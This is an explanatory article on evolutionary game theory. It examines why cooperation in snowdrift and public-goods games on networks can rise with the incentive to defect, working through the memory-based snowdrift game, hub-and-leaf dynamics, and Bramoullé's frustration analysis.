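# When a stronger incentive to defect raises cooperation: non-monotonic cooperation in snowdrift and public-goods games on networks

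## What is the snowdrift game, and what should a greater temptation do?

The snowdrift game models cooperation between two players who both want a job done but would each rather leave it to the other. In the simplest version, fewer players do the job as leaving it to the other becomes more profitable, as one would expect. But in some models where players interact only with their neighbours on a network, a stronger incentive to shirk increases cooperation, up to a point.

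### Two drivers and one parameter

Two drivers heading home are stuck on opposite sides of a snowdrift. Each can get out and shovel (cooperate) or stay in the warm car (defect). Getting home is worth b to each driver, and clearing the road takes c in labour, where b is larger than c. If both shovel, they split the work and each gets b − c/2. If only one shovels, both still get home, but the one who shovelled gets b − c and the other gets b. If neither shovels, both get nothing. This version of the story comes from *Cooperation in structured populations* (2004), an online tutorial by the biologist Hauert to a paper he wrote with Michael Doebeli.

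A driver's best reply is always the opposite of what the other driver does. Staying in the car is better if the other driver shovels, since b is more than b − c/2, but shovelling is better if the other driver stays put, since b − c is more than 0. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, therefore class this as an anti-coordination game. Behavioural ecologists call it hawk-dove, and economists call it chicken. It fits any case where the person who does the work also benefits from it. Hauert's tutorial site EvoLudo gives the example of yeast cells that secrete an enzyme to break down food around them. A cell does best by living off its neighbours' enzyme, but if they make none, it does better to make its own.

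Two numbers, b and c, are one more than the game needs. Dividing every payoff by b − c/2 does not change which action pays more, and it sets the payoff for mutual cooperation to 1. The defector's payoff against a cooperator becomes b/(b − c/2), which is the same as 1 + c/(2b − c). The lone shoveller's becomes (b − c)/(b − c/2), or 1 − c/(2b − c). The same fraction turns up in both, so call it r:

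r = c/(2b − c)

| | the other cooperates | the other defects |
|---|---|---|
| cooperate | b − c/2, rescaled to 1 | b − c, rescaled to 1 − r |
| defect | b, rescaled to 1 + r | 0 |

For example, if b = 4 and c = 2, the raw payoffs are 3, 2, 4 and 0. Dividing by 3 gives 1, 2/3, 4/3 and 0, so r is 1/3. The value of r rises from near 0 when the cost of shovelling is tiny to near 1 when it almost equals the benefit of getting home.

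The payoff for defecting against a cooperator, 1 + r, is the temptation, which most papers write as T. Raising r increases T and lowers the lone cooperator's payoff by the same amount, so r does not measure temptation alone. For example, moving r from 0.2 to 0.4 raises T from 1.2 to 1.4 and cuts the lone cooperator's payoff from 0.8 to 0.6. This raises the advantage of defecting against a cooperator, which is r, and reduces the advantage of cooperating against a defector, which is 1 − r. A higher r therefore cannot favour cooperation within a single encounter, so if cooperation still rises, the reason must lie in whom each player meets and what those others are doing.

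R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for the lone cooperator. The snowdrift game has T > R > S > P, and the prisoner's dilemma has T > R > P > S. Zhong, Zheng and colleagues point out in *Networking Effects on Cooperation in Evolutionary Snowdrift Game* that the two games differ only in the order of P and S. Because of this difference, defection in the prisoner's dilemma gives the higher payoff whatever the other player does. The snowdrift game becomes a prisoner's dilemma once the cost of the labour exceeds the value of getting home (c above b, but below 2b), because a lone shoveller would then do better to stay stuck. This change occurs at r = 1, which is why r stops there.

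### The falling line

Now take a large population in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, a well-mixed population, and let x be the fraction who cooperate. A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability x and earns 1, and otherwise earns 1 − r. A defector earns 1 + r with probability x, and otherwise nothing. The average payoffs are

cooperating: x + (1 − x)(1 − r)

defecting: x(1 + r)

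Subtract the second from the first and nearly everything cancels. What remains is 1 − r − x. Cooperation therefore pays better while fewer than 1 − r of the population cooperate, and defection pays better once more than 1 − r do. If players drift towards whatever pays better, the population settles where the two are equal:

f_C = 1 − r

Here f_C is the cooperation level, the fraction of players who cooperate once the system has settled.

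| r | temptation | lone cooperator's payoff | cooperation level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 10% |

Hauert (2004), in *Well-mixed populations*, does the same calculation for any four payoffs and finds that the fraction of cooperators in the mixture is (S − P)/(T + S − R − P). This mixture is stable whenever S > P and T > R, the two inequalities that make the best reply the opposite of the other player's action. In the prisoner's dilemma the first inequality fails, and cooperators die out. Cooperators persist in the snowdrift game, but Doebeli and Hauert (2005), in *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*, stress that it is still a social dilemma, because everyone earns less at the mixture than they would if all cooperated. With the rescaled payoffs, each player earns 1 − r² instead of 1.

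So we would ordinarily expect cooperation to fall in a straight line, from full cooperation at r = 0 to none at r = 1. People in the laboratory also seem to respond to r. *If cooperation is likely punish mildly* (2013) describes snowdrift experiments at six values of r, in which r had a statistically significant effect on cooperation and cooperators did not persist when r was high.

### Networks

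In a network model, each player occupies a node and is linked to its neighbours. The number of neighbours is the player's degree, k. In every round, a player picks one action, uses it against all its neighbours, and receives the sum of the payoffs. A player with one cooperating and one defecting neighbour would do best to defect against the first and cooperate with the second, but it has to use the same action against both. A well-mixed population is the special case in which every player is linked to every other.

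The simplest networks are lattices, such as a square grid on which each player has four neighbours, or eight if diagonal ones count. Every player in a lattice has the same degree. The same is true at the start of the standard method for building a small-world network, by Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz, which places the players in a ring and links each to the nearest few on either side. The modeller then detaches one end of some of the links and reattaches it to a player chosen at random. A few of these shortcuts are enough to put any two players within a few steps of each other. Rewiring makes the players' degrees vary, but only a little. By the formula that Zhong and colleagues use, a ring with six neighbours per player has a standard deviation in degree of about 1.7 even after every link has been rewired.

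Scale-free networks contain a few players, called hubs, with far more neighbours than average. In the model of Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert (the BA network), the network grows one player at a time. Each newcomer links to m existing players, chosen with probability proportional to their degree, so early arrivals that get ahead keep getting further ahead. Szabó and Fáth, in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, give the resulting share of players with degree k as roughly 2m²/k³, which implies that the share with degree k or more is about m²/k². With m = 2, the average degree is four and only about one player in a hundred has twenty or more neighbours, but the best-connected player in a population of 10,000 should have about 200. Most players are small-degree nodes with two or three neighbours.

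### Update rules

The network determines who plays whom. A model also needs a rule for how players change their strategies, and the rules that matter most here fall into two families.

Under imitation, a player compares its payoff with a neighbour's and may copy the neighbour's action if the neighbour earned more. In one common version, the chance of copying is proportional to the difference in payoff. In another, the player copies whoever earned the most in the neighbourhood. Under best reply, a player works out the payoffs from cooperating and defecting against its neighbours' current actions, and takes the better option. It ignores what the neighbours earned. Szabó and Fáth note that this demands more of the player, who has to know all its options, including any that no neighbour is using. The player also has no foresight, because it treats its neighbours' current actions as fixed. In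 noisy versions, the player is more likely, but not certain, to choose the better action.

A cooperator surrounded by cooperators keeps cooperating if it updates by imitation, because it has no defector to copy. If it updates by best reply, it defects at once, because defecting pays 1 + r on every link instead of 1. Imitation therefore lets cooperators survive in solid clusters, whereas best reply in the snowdrift game tends to break clusters up and leave cooperators and defectors side by side. Takesue (2026), in *Myopic Best Response as a Double-Edged Mechanism in Networked Social Dilemmas*, likens the resulting patterns to a checkerboard.

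Hubs also have different effects under the two rules. An imitator compares its total payoff with another player's, and a hub with 200 neighbours can earn a total that no small-degree node could match, whatever either does. Some modellers, including Zhong and colleagues, divide payoffs by degree to remove that advantage. A best replier compares the totals it would get from cooperating and from defecting with the same neighbours, so dividing both by its degree doesn't change its choice. That choice depends only on whether the share of cooperators among its neighbours is above or below 1 − r, the same comparison as in the well-mixed population but made locally.

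In a well-mixed population, where everyone meets everyone, the choice of rule generally makes little difference to the outcome, but it can matter a great deal on a network. Roca and colleagues simulated the snowdrift game on a square lattice with eight neighbours per player. When players copied in proportion to the payoff difference, the lattice raised cooperation above the well-mixed level only for r below about 0.15, and lowered it beyond that. When players copied the most successful neighbour, the crossover came at about 0.7. Hauert and Doebeli had used the proportional rule when they reported, to general surprise, that spatial structure often inhibits cooperation in this game.

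That dispute was about whether a network puts cooperation above or below the line 1 − r. Whether cooperation still falls as r rises is a separate question, and a network can greatly change how cooperation depends on r without reversing the decline. On rings with six neighbours per player, Zhong and colleagues found that everyone ended up cooperating when r was below about 1/7 and nobody did when it was above about 5/7, a much steeper decline than in a well-mixed population. *Memory-Based Snowdrift Game on Networks*, by Wang, Ren and colleagues, reported in 2006 that cooperation on BA networks instead rose with r to a peak at an intermediate value.

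### The public-goods game

Many social dilemmas involve groups, and the standard model for these is the public-goods game. Each of G players puts either one unit or nothing into a common pool. The pool is multiplied by a factor F and shared equally among all G players, whether or not they contributed. If n players contribute, a defector receives Fn/G and a contributor Fn/G − 1. In this version the benefit is linear, meaning it grows in proportion to the number of contributors. Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2013), in *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations*, describe this linear form as the most popular choice. On a network, each player usually forms a group with all its neighbours and also joins the groups centred on those neighbours, so a player with four neighbours plays in five groups.

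A contributor gets back only F/G of the unit it contributes. As long as F is smaller than G, it loses 1 − F/G by contributing, whatever the rest of the group does. If F is also larger than 1, the group does best when everyone contributes. This makes the game a many-player prisoner's dilemma, not a many-player snowdrift game. In a well-mixed population, the baseline for F below G is no cooperation, whereas in the snowdrift game cooperation falls gradually as the temptation to defect grows. On lattices, some contributors can survive at values of F well below G, according to *Networks beyond pairwise interactions* (2020), a review of games and other processes in groups.

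The incentive to defect grows with r in the snowdrift game, but in the public-goods game it grows as the multiplication factor F falls. In a group of five, lowering F from 3 to 2 raises the net loss on each unit contributed from 0.4 to 0.6. Perc and colleagues, like many others, use r for the multiplication factor, so a high r can mean a strong incentive to defect in one paper and a weak one in the next. We would ordinarily expect cooperation to rise with F, so the counterpart of the snowdrift puzzle would be a range of F in which cooperation rises as F falls.

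## What did the first study of the effect find?

Wen-Xu Wang, Jie Ren, Guanrong Chen and Bing-Hong Wang designed the memory-based snowdrift game so that players would learn from their own past rather than from their neighbours' success. They took the idea of memory from the minority game, in which agents use a shared record of past rounds to guess which of two sides will be less crowded. On scale-free networks, cooperation peaked at r = 0.49 when players had four neighbours on average, and at r = 0.16 when they had eight.

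### The rule

After each round, every player replays it against all its neighbours with the opposite action, holding their actions fixed, and compares the two total payoffs. Wang and colleagues call this self-questioning. The player stores whichever action would have earned more, and its memory holds the last M of these answers. In the next round it cooperates with a probability equal to the share of C in its memory:

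P_C = N_C / M

Here N_C is the number of Cs among the M stored answers.

Suppose r = 0.4 and three of a player's four neighbours cooperate. Cooperating earns the player 1 from each cooperator and 0.6 from the defector, or 3.6 in total. Defecting earns 1.4 from each cooperator and nothing from the defector, or 4.2. So the player stores a D in its memory, whichever move it made. If its memory has seven slots and now holds five Cs and two Ds, it will cooperate in the next round with probability 5/7. If three of its neighbours keep cooperating, after a few more rounds every slot holds a D and the player defects with certainty.

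The memory therefore records what would have been best, not what the player did. This makes the rule a slow form of best reply. A player with a mixed memory acts partly at random, but a player whose neighbours have kept the same actions for M rounds plays its best reply to them. Once this is true of every player, they all stop changing their actions.

Wang and colleagues simulated 10,000 players for 10,000 rounds, starting each player with a random memory, and averaged the cooperation level over the second half of the rounds. For the scale-free results, they generated 30 BA networks and ran the game 20 times on each, so each data point is the average of 600 runs.

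### Lattices

As expected, cooperation on square lattices fell as r rose, but it fell in steps. The number of steps matched the number of neighbours each player had, four or eight. With four neighbours, cooperation dropped at r = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The share of cooperators among a player's neighbours can only be a multiple of one quarter, so the best reply changes only when 1 − r passes one of these values.

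Each step had its own spatial pattern. With four neighbours and r below 0.25, cooperators and defectors alternated in a chessboard pattern crossed by lines of extra cooperators. Between 0.25 and 0.5, defectors broke up the lines. With eight neighbours and r below 0.125, single defectors were surrounded by cooperators. As r rose, defectors appeared in adjacent pairs, then in bands, and just below r = 0.5 the two types formed a labyrinth with slightly more cooperators than defectors. Above 0.5, the same patterns returned in reverse order with the two types exchanged.

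This exchange follows from the rule. A player's best reply is to cooperate if the share of cooperators among its neighbours is below 1 − r, which is the same as saying that the share of defectors is above r. Swap the names of the two actions and replace r by 1 − r, and the condition is unchanged. Gao, Wang and Wang (2007), in *Self-questioning games and ping-pong effect in the BA network*, worked this out for a related game without memory, but the algebra also holds for the memory game, and on any network. If the starting memories favour neither action, then

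f_C(r) + f_C(1 − r) = 1

If the lattice raises cooperation above the well-mixed level at r, it therefore lowers it by the same amount at 1 − r. Wang and colleagues stressed that f_C on the lattice stayed slightly above 0.4 even when r was large, whereas Hauert and Doebeli had found that cooperators died out at large r. They concluded that the lattice promotes cooperation in their game. But if f_C is slightly above 0.4 at r = 0.9, it must be slightly below 0.6 at r = 0.1, where a well-mixed population would reach 0.9. The lattice therefore promoted cooperation only when r was high, and reduced it when r was low.

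Cooperators did not need memory to survive, either. In *Spatial snowdrift game with myopic agents*, Sysi-Aho, Saramäki and colleagues had already put players without memory on the same lattices. A player who would have done better with the other action switched to it with a fixed probability. Cooperation fell in the same steps and persisted over the whole range of r. With eight neighbours, the share of cooperators settled at about 0.7 for r = 0.2 and about 0.3 for r = 0.8, compared with 0.8 and 0.2 in a well-mixed population.

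They also worked out how high cooperation could go. At r = 0.1, a defector with eight neighbours is content only if all eight cooperate. They filled the lattice with repeating blocks that meet this condition and found that between one in nine and one in four players can be defectors. So f_C lies between 75% and 89%, and even the highest value is just below the well-mixed 90%.

### Scale-free networks

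On BA networks, cooperation instead rose with r, with interruptions, to a peak at r = 0.49 for an average degree of four and r = 0.16 for an average degree of eight. An early version of the paper also included scale-free networks built in another way, which let Wang and colleagues vary how quickly high-degree players become rare. Cooperation again peaked at an intermediate r and dropped sharply at certain values, but changing the mix of degrees made little difference. They concluded that the average degree is what matters.

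The paper's text gives the positions of the peaks, but their heights have to be read from the plotted curves. By symmetry, if cooperation is highest at r = 0.49, it must be lowest at r = 0.51. For an average degree of four, nearly the whole lower half of the range leads up to the peak, and cooperation falls from its highest level to its lowest as r increases by only 0.02. For an average degree of eight, the low point is at r = 0.84, so the fall stretches over most of the range.

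Wang and colleagues sorted the players by degree to find out who was cooperating. They used smaller networks of 1,000 players for this and compared a low value of r with the value at the peak.

| average degree | low r | r at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

At the peaks, defectors held almost all of the high-degree nodes, while cooperators held most of the nodes with very few neighbours. At the low values of r, defectors held fewer of the high-degree nodes.

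Wang and colleagues use this to explain the rise in cooperation. Hubs are rare, but they make up most of a small-degree node's neighbours. As r rises, more hubs defect, so the small-degree node faces more defectors. It gets 1 − r from each defector if it cooperates and nothing if it defects, so it cooperates, which they call "passive decision making". Small-degree nodes are the large majority, so the overall cooperation level rises.

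Cooperation was high in the memory game because the hubs defected, which surprised people who knew the earlier work on scale-free networks. Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco, whose players copied more successful neighbours, had found that cooperation was high because cooperators held all the hubs, with defectors surviving only on nodes of moderate degree.

The explanation accounts well for how small-degree players respond once the hubs defect. It explains less well why a higher r should make the hubs defect first, because that requires comparing what players of different degrees see around them. The evidence is also limited, since it consists of the distribution of actions at two values of r for each average degree.

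Their explanation of the fall after the peak is less convincing. They say that the payoff for cooperating is too small when r is very large. But a player surrounded by defectors still does better by cooperating at any r below 1, because cooperating yields 1 − r and defecting yields 0. And with an average degree of four, cooperation is already at its lowest at r = 0.51. It was lower at r = 0.1 than at 0.49, so by symmetry it is higher at 0.9 than at 0.51. A small payoff for cooperators therefore cannot explain the collapse, because cooperation partly recovers as that payoff shrinks further.

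### Memory length

With M = 1, cooperation oscillates. With only one slot, chance plays no part, so each player does whatever would have been best in the previous round, and all players choose simultaneously. If everyone has just defected, each player would have earned more by cooperating, so everyone cooperates in the next round. Each would then have earned more by defecting, so everyone defects again.

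Gao and colleagues call this the ping-pong effect. They studied it on BA networks with players who had no memory but sometimes made the worse choice by chance. When r was 0.5 and each new node had made two links on joining the network, the whole population swung between full cooperation and none. As r approached 0, it swung between full cooperation and half the players cooperating, because when everyone cooperates and r is 0, the two actions pay the same and players choose between them with equal probability. Averaged over time, these swings give cooperation levels of 0.5 and 0.75, which look the same as stable levels on a curve of average f_C against r.

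Sysi-Aho and colleagues avoided the problem by having players update one at a time in random order, and they detected no oscillations. They warned that simultaneous updating could produce oscillations if every discontented player switched at once. In the memory game, all players update simultaneously, but when M is larger than 1, those with mixed memories choose at random, which can keep the players from all switching together.

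Wang and colleagues report that memory length affected cooperation differently at each cooperation level. In the early version of the paper, they chose a memory length of M = 7, saying that much shorter or longer memories made the system unstable.

*An evolutionary game model for behavioral gambit of loyalists* (Alfinito, Barra and colleagues, 2018) later used the same kind of memory, with M = 4, in a game with a third option. There, the memory's length changed how long the population took to settle but had only a marginal effect on what players ended up doing. This doesn't quite agree with the earlier finding, though the third option may account for the difference.

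### The small-world result

The early version of the paper made a broader claim than the published one. Its abstract reported that cooperation was a non-monotonic function of r, rising over part of the range, on small-world networks as well as scale-free ones. Wang and colleagues built the small-world networks by randomly rewiring some links of the four-neighbour lattice. Cooperation peaked at about r = 0.2 however many links they rewired, and its curve had more steps than on the plain lattice. They said at the time that they did not know why cooperation peaked on either kind of network. In the final version, they dropped the small-world claim from the abstract and added the explanation based on small-degree nodes.

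Two of the four researchers were also on the team of Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2008), who published the result separately in *Randomness Effect on Cooperation in Memory-Based Snowdrift Game* and again found a peak at a specific temptation. Bing-Hong Wang's (2008) slides for a talk in Stockholm, *Study of prisoner's dilemma game, snowdrift game, and naming game*, give the settings as 10,000 players, a memory of two rounds, and a rewiring probability between 0 and 0.1. Rewiring at most about a tenth of the links was therefore enough to make cooperation rise with temptation in places, where it otherwise only fell. The peak was modest, though, as all the cooperation levels on the networks based on the four-neighbour lattice were between 0.35 and 0.65.

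Small-world networks have no real hubs, so if cooperation can peak there too, the effect cannot depend on a handful of players with hundreds of neighbours. But rewiring still gives some players more neighbours than others, and *Cooperation in the snowdrift game on directed small-world networks* (Qiu, Hadzibeganovic and colleagues, 2010) suggests that the peak may depend on this difference. In its variant of the game, links run one way, and each player plays against exactly four others, however many shortcuts the network has. Players question themselves as in the memory game, then switch with a probability that grows with what they would have gained. Cooperation only fell as r rose. On networks whose links stayed fixed, it dropped sharply at r = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, just as on the ordinary four-neighbour lattice.

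Shortcuts alone therefore do not produce a peak under this rule. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of neighbours, because the players in Qiu and colleagues' model also had no memory.

### Should anyone encourage defection?

In the early version of their paper, Wang and colleagues concluded from their result that giving defectors suitable advantages could best enhance cooperation, and suggested that this might hold for real systems with small-world or scale-free structure. Zhang and colleagues likewise wrote of "properly encouraging selfish actions".

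Raising r also lowers the lone cooperator's payoff, so the simulations do not quite test a policy of subsidizing defectors while leaving cooperators' payoffs unchanged. Wang and colleagues measured how many players cooperated but not how much they earned, and a policymaker would presumably care about both.

Even someone who cared only about the number of cooperators would have to set r very precisely. On a BA network with an average degree of four, the best value of r is 0.49 and the worst is 0.51, so encouraging selfishness slightly too much would be worse than not encouraging it at all. The best value also depends on the number of neighbours. On the network with an average degree of eight it is 0.16, well below the best value for an average degree of four.

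The advice also assumes that players have to take part. Alfinito and colleagues let theirs opt out of the snowdrift game for a small payoff that did not depend on r but shrank as more players opted out. They ran this on BA networks of 10,000 players with an average degree of four, the same size and average degree as in one of the original experiments. As r rose, more players opted out, and once they did, the share of cooperators never grew with r. Defectors always outnumbered cooperators, even among those who stayed in the game. At high r, the few remaining cooperators sat on relatively well-connected nodes, whereas in the original game the poorly connected players were left to cooperate. A poorly connected player in the original game shovels because the only alternative is to stay stuck in the snow, but here it could opt out.

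## Why can cooperation rise when defection pays more?

If a player's neighbours don't change their actions, a higher r can only switch that player from cooperating to defecting. But when a player with fifty neighbours starts to defect, many of those neighbours may do better by cooperating, and the population can end up with more cooperators. A higher r has this effect regularly only if players with many neighbours respond to r and players with few neighbours respond to those highly connected players.

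### Each player's threshold

Suppose a player has k neighbours, of whom m cooperate. If it cooperates, it earns 1 from each of the m cooperators and 1 − r from each of the k − m defectors. If it defects, it earns 1 + r from each cooperator and nothing from the defectors.

cooperating: m + (k − m)(1 − r)

defecting: m(1 + r)

The first minus the second is k(1 − r) − m. The player therefore does better by cooperating exactly when

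m/k < 1 − r

Gao and colleagues write the difference as k(1 − f − r), where f is the share of cooperators among the neighbours. Because the difference is proportional to k, a hub loses more from a wrong choice than a small-degree node does, and in their noisy version of the rule a hub makes fewer mistakes for a given f. Under exact best reply, only the sign of the difference matters, and it depends only on f and r.

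The same steps work if the lone cooperator's payoff S and the temptation T vary separately, with mutual cooperation still worth 1 and mutual defection 0. The threshold is then S/(S + T − 1). *Promotion of cooperation on networks?* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2009) gives the same fraction as the level where cooperation settles in a well-mixed snowdrift game. With S = 1 − r and T = 1 + r, the denominator is 1 and the fraction is 1 − r.

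A subsidy for defectors that raises T from 1.4 to 1.8 but leaves the lone cooperator's payoff, S, at 0.6 would lower the threshold from 0.6 to about 0.43. Best repliers respond only to the threshold, so the subsidy would change cooperation just as raising r from 0.4 to about 0.57 would in the one-parameter game.

A player does better by cooperating when the share of its neighbours who defect is greater than r. The table gives the smallest number of defecting neighbours for which this is true.

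| neighbours | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 20 | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| 200 | 21 | 61 | 91 |

A player with one neighbour does the opposite of that neighbour at every r. A player with two neighbours changes its rule only at r = 0.5. Below that value it cooperates if at least one neighbour defects, and above it only if both do. Away from r = 0.5, a small change in r can affect such a player only by changing what its neighbours do. But a hub with 200 neighbours changes its rule every time r rises by 0.005.

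### One hub

The simplest network with a hub is a star, in which one player is linked to n others, the leaves, which have no other links. Each leaf does the opposite of the hub. If the hub cooperates, all the leaves defect, and the hub does best to keep cooperating. If the hub defects, all the leaves cooperate, and the hub does best to keep defecting. Both arrangements are therefore equilibria, meaning that nobody would gain by switching alone. They are the only two equilibria, whatever the value of r, and they have one cooperator and n cooperators respectively.

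Although r doesn't affect the equilibria, it can affect which one the players reach. The following calculation is an illustration, not a published result. It assumes that every player starts as a cooperator or a defector with equal probability, that players update one at a time in random order, and that each picks its exact best reply. It also assumes that n is large, so almost exactly half of the leaves start as cooperators.

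When r = 0.3, the hub prefers to cooperate as long as fewer than 70% of the leaves do. If the hub starts as a cooperator, every leaf that updates becomes a defector. The share of cooperating leaves falls from 50%, so the hub still prefers to cooperate when its turn comes.

If the hub starts as a defector, every leaf that updates becomes a cooperator, and the share of cooperating leaves climbs from 50% towards 100%. It passes 70% once 40% of the leaves have updated. The hub switches to cooperation if its first turn comes before then, and otherwise stays a defector. It never changes after that turn, because leaves that update later only strengthen its reason to keep its strategy. The hub is equally likely to come anywhere in the order, so the probability that its first turn comes after the share passes 70% is 60%. It starts as a defector half the time, so it ends as one with probability 0.5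 × 0.6 = 0.3.

For any r below 0.5, the share of cooperating leaves passes 1 − r once a fraction 1 − 2r of them have updated. The hub therefore ends as a defector with probability 0.5 × 2r = r. Above 0.5, the same argument with the two actions exchanged gives r again. With probability r there are n cooperators among the n + 1 players, and otherwise there is one, so on average

f_C = [1 + (n − 1)r]/(n + 1)

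| r | star with 99 leaves | well-mixed population |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.10 |

Cooperation on the star therefore rises with r almost as steeply as it falls in a well-mixed population. But it starts from a very low level, and the star has fewer cooperators than a well-mixed population at every r below 0.5. These figures are averages over many stars. On any one star with 99 leaves, either 1% or 99% of players cooperate, and a higher r makes 99% more likely.

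The hub's probability of ending as a defector is exactly r only because the players move in random order. If the hub always moved last, all the leaves would already have adapted to its starting action, and it would end as a defector half the time at any r. If it always moved first, it would see half of its leaves cooperating, so it would cooperate whenever r was below 0.5 and defect whenever r was above 0.5. A higher r never makes the hub less likely to defect, whatever the order. With a random order, the probability is still r if every player, including the hub, starts as a cooperator with some probability other than one half.

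The players have to take turns. If they all updated at once, a star whose hub started as a defector would never settle at r below 0.5. Everyone would cooperate after the first round, and the ping-pong effect would follow. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Networked Anti-Coordination Games Meet Graphical Dynamical Systems*, show that players in games of this kind always reach an equilibrium if they switch to their best replies one at a time. This takes at most three times as many switches as there are links, or 297 for a star with 99 leaves.

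### Several linked hubs

Five years before the memory game appeared, the economist Yann Bramoullé showed in *Complementarity and Social Networks* (2001) that making an action more profitable can reduce the number of players who choose it. He studied anti-coordination games, which include the snowdrift game. Wang and colleagues do not cite this work.

Bramoullé's method starts from a quantity that every best reply reduces. For the snowdrift game, this quantity is the sum of r for every link between two cooperators and 1 − r for every link between two defectors. A player that switches from defection to cooperation removes 1 − r for each defecting neighbour and adds r for each cooperating one. The total falls exactly when m/k is below 1 − r, which is the threshold rule. *A note on anti-coordination and social interactions* (2012) calls this kind of total the frustration function.

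If players occasionally make mistakes, and mistakes that lower their payoff more are rarer, the population eventually leaves the first equilibrium it reaches. As mistakes become very rare, the population is nearly always in one of the equilibria with the lowest frustration. On a star, both equilibria have zero frustration because every link joins a cooperator to a defector. They are therefore equally likely in the long run, and average cooperation is one half at every r. The rise in cooperation with r on a single star depends on how players get from a random start to their first equilibrium.

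Links between hubs can produce a rise that lasts. In Bramoullé's example, every hub has a link to every other hub and to n leaves of its own. The leaves do the opposite of their hub, so their links add no frustration. Only the links among the hubs matter, and there the hubs are a small well-mixed population in which about a share 1 − r cooperate. Each defecting hub has n cooperating leaves, so the overall cooperation level is about

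[(1 − r) + rn]/(n + 1) = [1 + (n − 1)r]/(n + 1)

This is the same formula as for the star, but it comes from a different argument. On the star, r is the probability that the single hub defects, while here it is roughly the share of hubs that defect.

With four hubs and two leaves each, there are twelve players, and the equilibria with the lowest frustration are as follows.

| r | cooperating hubs | cooperating leaves | all cooperators |
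|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/3 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 8 | 5 of 12 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| above 2/3 | 1 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 7 of 12 |

Bramoullé calls the change among the hubs the center effect and the opposite change among the leaves the border effect. With one leaf per hub, the two effects cancel, and with two or more, the border effect is larger.

The table depends on the assumption about rare mistakes, because this network has other equilibria. At r = 0.2, for example, all four hubs could cooperate while all eight leaves defect. Each hub would then have three cooperators among its five neighbours, below the 80% threshold.

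Bramoullé also proved that a higher payoff r has a predictable effect on links, though not on the number of cooperators. In the equilibria with the lowest frustration, the number of links between two cooperators never rises with r, and the number between two defectors never falls. In the twelve-player example, links between cooperators fall from three to one to none as the number of cooperators rises from five to seven.

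We can't expect a similar formula for every network, because finding the equilibrium with the lowest frustration is computationally hard in general when the two actions are equally attractive. Bramoullé conjectured that the problem is also hard when one action is much more attractive than the other, and *A note on anti-coordination and social interactions* confirmed this. For scale-free networks, researchers therefore rely on simulations and rough estimates.

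### From the star to a scale-free network

Wang and colleagues' explanation for scale-free networks has the same two parts as the explanation for the star. Defectors take over the hubs as r rises, and the small-degree nodes respond by cooperating. The second part depends on their statement that most neighbours of small-degree nodes are large-degree nodes. *Degree Correlation in Scale-Free Graphs* (Fotouhi and Rabbat, 2013) derives a formula for the degrees of a player's neighbours on a large BA network, which can be used to check this statement.

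With an average degree of four, half of the players have two neighbours and another fifth have three. A player with two neighbours has gained no links since joining the network, so its neighbours are the two players it chose then. Each of those has at least three neighbours. By the formula, 73% of them have five or more, 39% have ten or more and 20% have twenty or more. Only about 5% of all players have ten or more neighbours, so small-degree nodes have far more than their share of well-connected neighbours. But most of their neighbours count as hubs only if a hub can have as few as five or six links.

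When r is below 0.5, one defecting neighbour is enough to make a two-neighbour player cooperate, so only one of its neighbours has to be a hub for the explanation to hold. If the degrees of the two neighbours are roughly independent, about 63% of such players have at least one neighbour with ten or more links.

The hubs' neighbourhoods also resemble the star. For a player with fifty neighbours, the formula implies that about 60% of those neighbours have degree four or less and fewer than 10% have degree twenty or more, so a hub responds mainly to low-degree nodes.

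A rough calculation helps explain why hubs defect at r = 0.49, where cooperation peaked in the simulations with an average degree of four, but not at r = 0.1. Suppose half of the players, chosen at random, cooperate at the start. A hub with fifty neighbours sees about half of them cooperating, which is below the threshold at both values of r, so its first best reply is usually to cooperate. Its neighbours also choose their best replies to the random start. A neighbour with two links defects if both of its own neighbours cooperate, which has a probability of one quarter, and otherwise cooperates. Repeating this calculation for every degree gives the share of the hub's neighbours that cooperate next.

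| r | share of the hub's neighbours that now cooperate | share above which the hub defects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 88% | 90% |
| 0.49 | about 63% | 51% |

At r = 0.1 the share falls just short of the threshold, so the hub usually keeps cooperating, which gives its small neighbours a reason to defect. At r = 0.49 the share is well above it, so the hub usually defects and its small neighbours have a reason to cooperate. The calculation follows only the first two responses, and the margin at r = 0.1 is narrow, but it explains why the hubs should be the ones to change. Small-degree nodes mostly respond to a random start by cooperating at both values of r, but this is usually enough to make a hub defect only at the higher value.

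The simulations match both rows. At r = 0.1, unlike at the peak, Wang and colleagues found cooperators on almost all the high-degree nodes and defectors on most of the low-degree ones. They also found that, over the whole range of r, the defectors' average degree rose and fell in nearly the same way as the cooperation level and dropped suddenly at the same values of r. Cooperation is therefore high when defectors occupy the hubs, but this correlation doesn't establish which causes the other.

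### Evidence from the best-shot game

The related best-shot game gives better evidence on cause and effect. In this game, a player wants to contribute only if none of its neighbours does, as when one person in a group of friends buys a tool that the others can borrow. The best reply is the same in the snowdrift game when r is so close to 1 that one cooperating neighbour is enough to make even the largest hub defect.

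Dall'Asta, Pin and Ramezanpour (2010), in *Optimal equilibria of the best shot game*, asked how a planner could reduce the number of contributors, since one contributor can serve many neighbours. On a star where all the leaves contribute, paying the centre to contribute is enough, because the leaves then stop. The planner changes only the centre's incentive, so the leaves must be responding to the centre.

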